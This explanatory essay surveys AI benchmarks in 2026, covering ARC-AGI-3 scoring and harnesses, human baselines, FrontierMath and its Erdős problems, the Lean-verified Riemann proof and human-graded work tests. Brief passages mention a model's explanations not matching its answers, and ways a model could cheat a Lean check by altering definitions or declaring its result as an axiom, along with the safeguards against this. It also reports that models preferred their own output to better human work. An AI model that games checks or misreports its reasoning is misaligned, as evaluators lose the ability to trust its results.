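That evidence has weaknesses too, since an unintended rule isn't necessarily worse than the intended one. If two rules fit every example, the puzzle has two defensible answers, and Langenfeld and colleagues accepted any rule that worked when they marked Bongard problems. This objection is persuasive for a rule about shapes that the designer hadn't thought of, but much less so for a rule about digits, because the digits are an arbitrary code that has nothing to do with the picture.

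A more serious problem is that a model may state a rule other than the one it used. Its explanations may not match its answers, as happened with o1 on Bongard's puzzles. People may also solve a task by eye and then describe their method badly. Researchers could test a model without relying on explanations by recolouring the tasks at random and checking whether it still solves them. Its accuracy would fall if it had relied on the digits that encode the colours, but not if it had found the intended concept.

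It is also debatable whether text or images make the fairer comparison with people. With text, the model gets the exact position of every cell and doesn't have to see the grid. People get images, but images test eyesight and reasoning together. The 77% score on text is more relevant to a claim about reasoning, but the 6% on images is serious evidence against a claim that the model can do what people do when they look at a puzzle. Both scores are for a model from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

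ARC-AGI-3 leans towards text, because an AI player receives each picture as a grid of colour numbers (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception, so a high score is no evidence that a model can see well.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

A player must complete all of a game's levels to finish it. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, because a player who needs fewer moves has learned from less experience. The move count is a practical substitute for the learning efficiency in Chollet's formula. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

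For each level, the score compares h, the number of moves in the human baseline, with a, the number the AI used:

Level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100 moves, it gets 1%. An AI that needs fewer moves than the human baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which can help make up for a slower level, but no game can score above 100%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

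Suppose an AI completes the first four of five levels, taking twice as many moves as the baseline on each. Those levels are worth 10 of the 15 available points, and the AI earns 25% of that. Its score is about 17%, even though most people would say it did quite well at a game with no instructions.

In a forum post, momom2 objects that squaring the ratio and weighting the hard levels push scores for below-human performance towards zero, so the score mainly distinguishes between AIs that play near the human level. ARC Prize argues that without the square, an AI that used twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks, and near-human play would be hard to distinguish from clumsy play. Both describe the formula correctly. Because it pushes lower scores towards zero, the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% exaggerates how suddenly the models improved.

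### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The best verified score on the semi-private games, the 55 that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, rose only from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead. On September 3, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a long session.

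ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. These figures are for OpenAI's harness at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games, but this held only for systems that try many moves blindly. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually uses about as few moves as a person.

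The model's notes partly show how it did this. In a game with rotating and extending parts, it recorded the current state and the next steps in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When researchers let it run code in a separate test, it also wrote small programs for the game. For tu93, it wrote one program to find a way through the maze, another for the fights, a third for the moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

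Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this vindicating. A cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks outside the benchmark.

The model was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The testers finished fewer than half of the public games they tried, so a completed game cost perhaps $35, about a tenth of what the model cost. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, then whether this run is evidence of AGI depends on whether efficiency is measured in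 moves or money.

### The model or the harness?

The two runs of the model, which scored 37 points apart, used harnesses that keep different information between turns. Models that reason at length produce a lot of hidden working before each reply. The standard harness carries only the reply over to the next turn, so the reply has to include anything the model will need later. OpenAI's harness also keeps the hidden working from earlier turns, and condenses the session when it gets too long, a process called compaction.

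A person playing under the standard conditions would forget their reasoning after each move, except what they had written in a note. People can learn to work that way, but ARC Prize's human testers did not have to. They had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning, so in this respect OpenAI's harness matches the human test more closely.

Constantin (2026) made the case against the higher figure in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and some of the results support it. With OpenAI's harness, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no extended reasoning. With the standard harness, it never scored above 62.7%, even at the maximum setting. The choice of harness therefore affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

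But the harness can't account for the whole result. In July, OpenAI had already tried the same two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they tripled the model's scores. Sol's verified score was 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. Tripling these gives about 23% and 40%. Both are far below 99.9%, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal.

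The low score without retained reasoning and compaction still understated what Sol could do. In one public game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with both features, so it would have been wrong to rule out this ability based on the leaderboard.

ARC Prize originally planned to report official scores without a harness because it believed a truly general system shouldn't need one. It had good evidence that some harnesses produce misleading scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. In such a case, much of the ability comes from people who know what the games are like.

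In Zeng and colleagues' harness, a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. On the public games, two Claude models together scored about 99% with this harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. The public games are also easier, and anyone can study them in advance.

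OpenAI's harness is different because its features are available for any long task, not just ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize accepted this distinction in September and now publishes both scores. The November results also included both, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own methods |
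|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the newer models are from Faisal. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.) The benchmark is saturated in the right-hand column, since a spread of 2.5 points on 55 games is almost no evidence of which model is better. In the left-hand column, the best and worst scores differ by 31 points, so the standard harness is still useful for comparing models, even if it understates what each can do.

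However, it compares them on how well they decide what to write down when everything else will be lost. That ranking is of little use to a buyer whose software keeps the model's reasoning.

Small open models with elaborate harnesses have also become competitive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its model saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it could consult after its working memory filled up. It was not trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many small choices in design and training, which fits the pattern in the table, where memory matters about as much as the model.

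### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark with the claim: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures are on different scales. The 0.26% is an efficiency score that penalises every unnecessary move, while the 100% means only that at least two testers on the panel finished each game.

A game that one person in ten can finish sometimes passes that filter by luck, and a game that 20% of people can finish is more likely to pass than not. Suppose ten people try the second game independently. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.268. The game stays in the benchmark in every other case, so it passes with a probability of

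1 − 0.107 − 0.268 ≈ 0.62.

A game that four out of five people would fail therefore has a 62% chance of counting as 100% solvable by humans. If a game fails, the designers revise it and test it again. If the revision did not change the difficulty, the game's chance of passing at least one of the two tests would be 1 − 0.376², or about 86%.

Adding testers makes the filter even weaker. The plan was for ten people to try each game, but the actual number for the public games ranged from 10 to 54. With 14 testers, the game in this example would pass about 80% of the time. Two of the public games passed with the minimum of two successes.

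The filter removes broken games, but those that pass can still be hard. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the human players finished, and the private games are harder for both people and AI.

ARC Prize doesn't report what the average person would score under the rules that apply to AI, but its published data put an upper limit on that score. A player's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of the levels they completed. In the seven-level game ka59, three of the ten testers finished and could have scored up to 100%. One completed six levels (at most 75%), one completed five (54%), two completed one (4%) and three completed none. The average for these ten testers is therefore at most about 44%.

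Five of the public games had exactly ten testers, so the data cover everybody who tried them. The same calculation gives upper limits of 44%, 46%, 71%, 74% and 100% for these games, an average of about 67%. The true average must be lower, because the calculation assumes that nobody wasted a move. This is consistent with momom2's estimate, based on ARC Prize's graphs, that people average between 40% and 80%.

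GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is thus roughly the most an average tester could have scored on those five games, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% is well above it. The human and model scores come from different games, but the private ones should, if anything, have lowered the human average. Leading models have probably passed ARC-AGI-3 even under the harsher conditions, if the standard is the typical person rather than the panel.

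At launch, the human baseline for moves was the number used by the second-best player on each level, so a typical successful player would not have scored 100%. Someone who used 1.5 times the baseline number of moves on every level would have scored 44%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that nobody else could match. ARC Prize put the effect of the change at about half a percentage point.

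GPT-6 Astra beat this median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who gave up or got stuck, so on the later levels, where many players have dropped out, the model is being compared with a fairly capable group. The result doesn't show that the model beat the best human players.

### Can such tests show that AGI is absent, or present?

When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize defined the distance to AGI as the set of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It wrote that when nobody can find any more such tasks, "we will have achieved AGI". This definition also implies that AGI has not been achieved as long as people can still find them.

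The first half follows quite directly from ARC Prize's definition of AGI. If a general system can acquire any skill that a person can, one skill that people pick up easily and the system can't is enough to show that it isn't general, however well it does elsewhere. ARC Prize used this argument when it released its human data, writing "We do not yet have AGI".

But a low score is only a counterexample if the system lacks the skill being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game when two settings were changed, and its original result reflected what the harness discarded. Similarly, o3 scored 6% on images of ConceptARC tasks partly because it couldn't see them properly. A blind person would also fail a puzzle shown on a screen, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Before a gap can count against AGI, somebody has to rule out such explanations, for instance by trying other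 formats and harnesses.

The argument also depends on what "easy" means. If it means that two people in ten can do a task, most individuals lack many of the skills on the list, and a strict reading would imply that most people aren't generally intelligent. The first half of the argument is much stronger when nearly everyone can do the task. Few of the ARC-AGI-3 games meet this condition, but some Bongard problems do, such as the one about right and left that 18 of 20 people solved and all eight models missed in 2024.

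Some gaps between humans and AI may be real but trivial. People fall for optical illusions that would not fool a simple program, and this is rarely held against human intelligence. An AI might likewise keep a few odd blind spots while doing almost all the work that people do. It would not be AGI by the definition, but a benchmark of puzzles can't settle whether that matters to an employer or a government.

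The second half is weaker, because benchmark builders could fail to find such tasks even if they exist. They look for tasks that take minutes, fit on a screen and have an answer that a computer can check. Most people can also learn a trade over several months or earn the trust of colleagues, but nobody can turn these into a twenty-minute game. If the remaining gaps between people and AI are mostly of this sort, benchmark builders could run out of new puzzles long before AI can do everything that most people can.

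The history of the series also gives reason to doubt that a passing score means AI can solve every kind of puzzle people find easy. In December 2024 the o3 preview beat the average person on ARC-AGI-1, which AI had struggled with for five years. Within three months, ARC-AGI-2 introduced new puzzles that were easy for people but hard for AI, and ARC-AGI-3 did the same a year later.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It described GPT-6 Astra as a step change in ability, but noted that the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world.

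Strictly speaking, this is consistent with its earlier definition, which requires the list to be empty, because saturating one benchmark removes only some of the tasks. But it also means that no score can ever confirm the second half. Researchers can say at most that they searched hard in many different places and found nothing. That would be evidence for AGI, and it would be stronger if the search were more varied and included more people who wanted to find a gap.

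Someone could accept all this and still defend the argument as a practical rule. If thousands of motivated people can't think of anything that ordinary people do easily and a system does badly, it may make little difference whether a gap exists somewhere. This seems reasonable if the search covers long, open-ended work as well as puzzles, which so far it mostly hasn't.

ARC Prize's next benchmark may not be a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. In September, ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Most people have never invented anything important, and very few could improve an AI system. If the new tasks are that hard,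 nearly everybody would fail them too. To keep comparing AI with ordinary people, ARC Prize would need tasks that call for small inventions most people can make in an afternoon, and a way to grade answers that nobody thought of in advance.

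## 2026: perfect olympiad scores and the tests that followed

At the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026, two AI systems solved all six problems, so the contest can no longer rank the best systems. By then researchers were testing AI on harder mathematics, including problems that nobody had solved. Instead of setting exam questions, others were asking experts to judge an AI system's work as they would judge a person's.

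### Two perfect scores in Shanghai

One of the two systems was dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) describes it as the lightest of three models in its family. The other came from Huawei, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Both scored 42, seven points more than the best systems a year earlier.

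A system can get a perfect score without being able to solve every olympiad problem. If it had an independent 61% chance of solving each problem, it would solve all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The problems also vary from year to year, so a system could score a perfect 42 one year and fail a problem as hard as Problem 6 of 2025 the next.

Researchers can still use the contest to measure reliability by running a system many times on the same six problems and counting the complete proofs, though this takes much more marking than a single entry. They can also compare cost and time, since two systems with 42 points might differ a hundredfold in the computing they need.

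The marks don't reflect how good a correct proof is, either. A complete proof earns full marks whether it takes half a page or ten pages. A mathematician who wants to learn from a proof may care more about its clarity than about a point or two.

The olympiad also remains a good test for small, cheap models, because its problems are new each summer.

### FrontierMath and its short answers

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and the leading models at first scored under 2%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The original problems came in three tiers. First-tier problems are about as hard as olympiad problems or difficult undergraduate work, and third-tier problems resemble the research questions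 a new doctoral student might meet.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath. The tier's contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent some weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into one question. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A computer checks the answer, so nobody has to read the model's argument.

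This makes marking easy, but as with any test that checks only answers, a model can get the right answer without justifying it. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its 50 problems across all runs, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts.

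The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra also solved Pantone's problem, the last one that no model had solved, by a method close to his own. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as did OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's website had once suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, but models had solved all of them within 14 months of the 5% score.

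The top scores are now too close to show which model is better. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the remaining 43 Tier 4 problems private. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41, and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% corresponds to 37. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solved everything that Claude Fable 5 solved, plus three more problems. If the models were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better.

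FrontierMath also had many more faulty questions than its builders had realised. OpenAI noticed errors while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians rechecked them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the faults affected 19 of 50 problems. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

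An audit that relies on AI models for its first pass can miss some errors. A model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the official one. If the model and the problem's author made the same mistake, the problem would probably stay in the benchmark, and models would keep getting credit for a wrong answer.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an advantage. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on Tier 4 without that access.

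### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

Early in 2026, Skuse wrote in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that hard questions with clean, simple answers were already becoming difficult to invent. One alternative is to ask questions whose answers experts don't know. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a benchmark of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each solution is a definite object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a computer can easily check.

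Most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement, so Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to check proofs. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them, and in August 2026 he picked the most difficult and interesting of the 652 that were still open. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

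In a 2026 lecture about AI's successes in research, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail on, so nobody can calculate a success rate. He also said that they often don't reveal how much computing they used or how much help mathematicians gave. *FrontierMath Erdős* addresses these complaints with a fixed list of problems. Every model works on them alone with the same budget, and Epoch AI publishes the failures too.

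Problem 1, for example, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. A set of n numbers allows 2ⁿ selections, including the empty one, and Erdős thought that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. (In 3, 5, 6, 7 it is 7/16 of 2⁴.) GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. For any positive fraction, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

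In the official test, each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

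Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with a larger budget and a different set-up. Counting every attempt, the model solved five of the 68. The benchmark score is still 3%, because the further attempts were made under much more generous and less systematic conditions.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
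| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempts would succeed. The official run cost roughly $10,000 per solution.

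A pricing error slightly complicates the official score. OpenAI hadn't yet published the price of GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software used the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about half the true one. As a result, some attempts cost up to $572. Epoch AI corrected for this by rejecting a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. But the model had planned its work around an incorrect budget display, which still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300. With an accurate display, it might have worked faster and solved more, or given up on a good idea too early.

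### An exam without an answer key

A test made of unsolved problems has no human baseline in the ordinary sense. Everyone who has tried these problems has failed, so the human score is zero regardless of ability, and researchers can't say how long an expert would need. They can compare AI systems with each other, but a score of 3% doesn't show whether a system is better or worse than a typical mathematician, who would be unlikely to solve any of the 68 problems in three days.

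The difficulty of each problem is unknown too. Bloom could judge how hard a problem looked and how much attention it had received. Erdős offered larger prizes for some problems than for others, but he was also guessing at their difficulty. Problem 74 turned out to be easy for GPT-6 Astra, which solved it every time, once for $47. The model failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems. Some of those might need only a slightly better model and others might need ideas that no system will have for years, but a low score doesn't show which.

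A rise in the score is equally hard to interpret. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom would be surprised if one insight solved all seven, but if it did, that single idea would raise a model's score by ten points.

A perfect score may also be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the kind the benchmark asks for. If so, the highest possible score is somewhere between 60% and 90%. *FrontierMath Erdős* mostly avoids this problem by accepting a disproof as well as a proof, though a conjecture could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

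Each problem is also useful for only a limited time, because later models may train on its published solution. By October 29, 2026, less than three months after the test's release, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the proofs came from an internal model.

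Epoch AI plans to deal with contamination by excluding any problem solved before a new model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. This prevents the new model from copying a known proof, but it also excludes every problem that older models had solved by that date. The older models tested by then will therefore all score zero, and the new one can only match or beat them. This is selection against models again, and it is hard to avoid with open problems. A fairer comparison would use models with the same cut-off date and run them before anyone publishes more solutions.

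Despite these weaknesses, success on an open problem is unusually strong evidence of ability, because the system can't have found the complete answer in its training data and has produced something mathematicians wanted. The weaknesses mainly affect what researchers can conclude from a failure or from a difference between two scores.

### What a Lean check settles

The most famous problem that AI has helped to solve, the Riemann hypothesis, wasn't part of any benchmark. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, every input for which the function equals zero lies on one particular line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI, Claude.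 In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to get through it. Yet Lean's users certified it as correct the next day, as the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They checked four things:

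- The statement was right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiled without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof was valid. Several checking programs, written separately in different programming languages, all accepted it.

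Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a Lean file can declare the result it is supposed to prove as a new axiom.

*FrontierMath Erdős* uses one of the same comparison tools, and it must guard against deliberate cheating as well as honest mistakes. A model could alter a definition to make the conjecture trivially true, or prove a similar-looking but different theorem. The software requires the statement and everything it depends on to match a trusted copy, then rechecks the whole proof in Lean on a separate system. The invalid proofs that language models confidently presented for the 2025 USAMO would receive no credit under this system.

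Lean can't check whether a statement in code expresses what a mathematician meant. Problem 741 on Bloom's website, which isn't among the 68, refers to the density of a set of whole numbers. This is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set, but it can be defined in several ways. An earlier AI system disproved the conjecture for one definition and proved it for another, and the conjecture remains open for a third. Lean confirmed both results, but people had to decide which answered Erdős's question. The risk of such a mismatch was lower for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had agreed on its Lean statement long before anyone had a proof. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, AI translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation.

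A computer also can't tell whether a proof is interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. They think GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, but they call this a first impression because deciding whether two proofs are essentially the same is subjective. Mathematicians will need time to understand all five solutions and say what is new in them.

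The Lean requirement can also make a model look less capable than it is. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that wasn't yet in the library. A model with a $300 budget might find an argument like that and run out of money while writing the code. The 3% therefore measures a model's ability to both find a proof and formalise it.

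The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence of how reliable AI is at mathematics, because it is a single success, a mathematician guided part of the work, and there is no published list of the problems that Claude tried and failed to solve. It does show that a person and an AI system can now solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 167 years.

### Asking people to judge the work

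Benchmark builders have options besides harder mathematics. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the older benchmarks as sets of text questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can solve within hours but AI can't. It argues that this combination no longer works and that a new test has to give up at least one of those features. A test made of open problems, for example, gives up the requirement that human experts can solve the questions.

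Epoch AI's staff tried a visual test instead of a text-based one. They bought a piece of flat-pack furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models which step in the instructions first used each part. In May 2026 the best models got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. This is close to what Bongard's puzzles were meant to be, an everyday visual task that people manage and AI doesn't, but one piece of furniture and a few informal trials are not enough for a benchmark.

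The essay's most interesting suggestion is that researchers could enter AI systems into the processes people already use to judge work that is hard to mark. Its example is the official marking of AI proofs at the 2025 IMO. An AI system might likewise try to publish a law review article, or to win a short-story contest or a conference's best-paper prize. The judges have long experience, and outsiders can easily understand a result such as "accepted by this journal".

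But the IMO is an unusually favourable example, because its markers have a detailed scheme for each problem. Judges of short stories have no comparable scheme, and may well disagree about which story is best. A prize is also a single result, so it is little evidence of how good a system usually is. If the judges know that a machine wrote an entry, they may be harsher or more lenient than usual. Journals and contests would also need time to read the entries, and AI systems can produce a great many.

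First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that the organisers solved in their own research but never published. For the second round, they ran four AI systems on ten problems and recruited thirty expert referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions without knowing its source. They judged correctness, originality, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission passed.

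These verdicts contain much more information than a Lean check, and they cover mathematics that would be very hard to formalise. Adamczewski and Bloom object that the verdicts are subjective and that the organisers must repeat all the refereeing for each new system. A Lean checker can test a new model the day it comes out, which suits a company that needs quick results to choose between models. A mathematician may care more about what a referee thinks of the argument.

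In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do, and human graders marked the results, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard on any task that Epoch AI expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

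The 17-point gap is a good reason not to choose a model by its benchmark scores alone. But all the tasks came from one small research organisation, Epoch AI, and a different selection of tasks could change the gap considerably. A model that is weak at Epoch AI's kind of research might do better at accounting or customer service.

Another source of doubt is that Epoch AI both set the standard and judged whether it was met. Its graders know how their own organisation likes reports written, so they may mark down an unfamiliar style that another employer would accept. Employees presumably also fall short of the standard sometimes. If graders marked staff and AI work together without knowing which was which, the results would show how often a person passes.

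The pass mark is also strict. A model can do most of a task well and still fail because of one bad section, so the models could have done a lot of useful work even though none passed any task. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre, which might satisfy an employer who would otherwise have hired a contractor.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder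 tasks.

Such measurements become harder partly because somebody has to pay skilled people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. If three people each did 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 4,050 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If the time horizon doubles in 3.6 months, tasks at the new limit take twice as many hours, and the models may have improved again before the people finish.

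METR's and Epoch AI's results can both be true because they tested different kinds of work. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers can be checked, and it requires the model to succeed only half the time. Epoch AI's graders judged ordinary office work with no single right answer, in which the model had to decide which findings were worth reporting.
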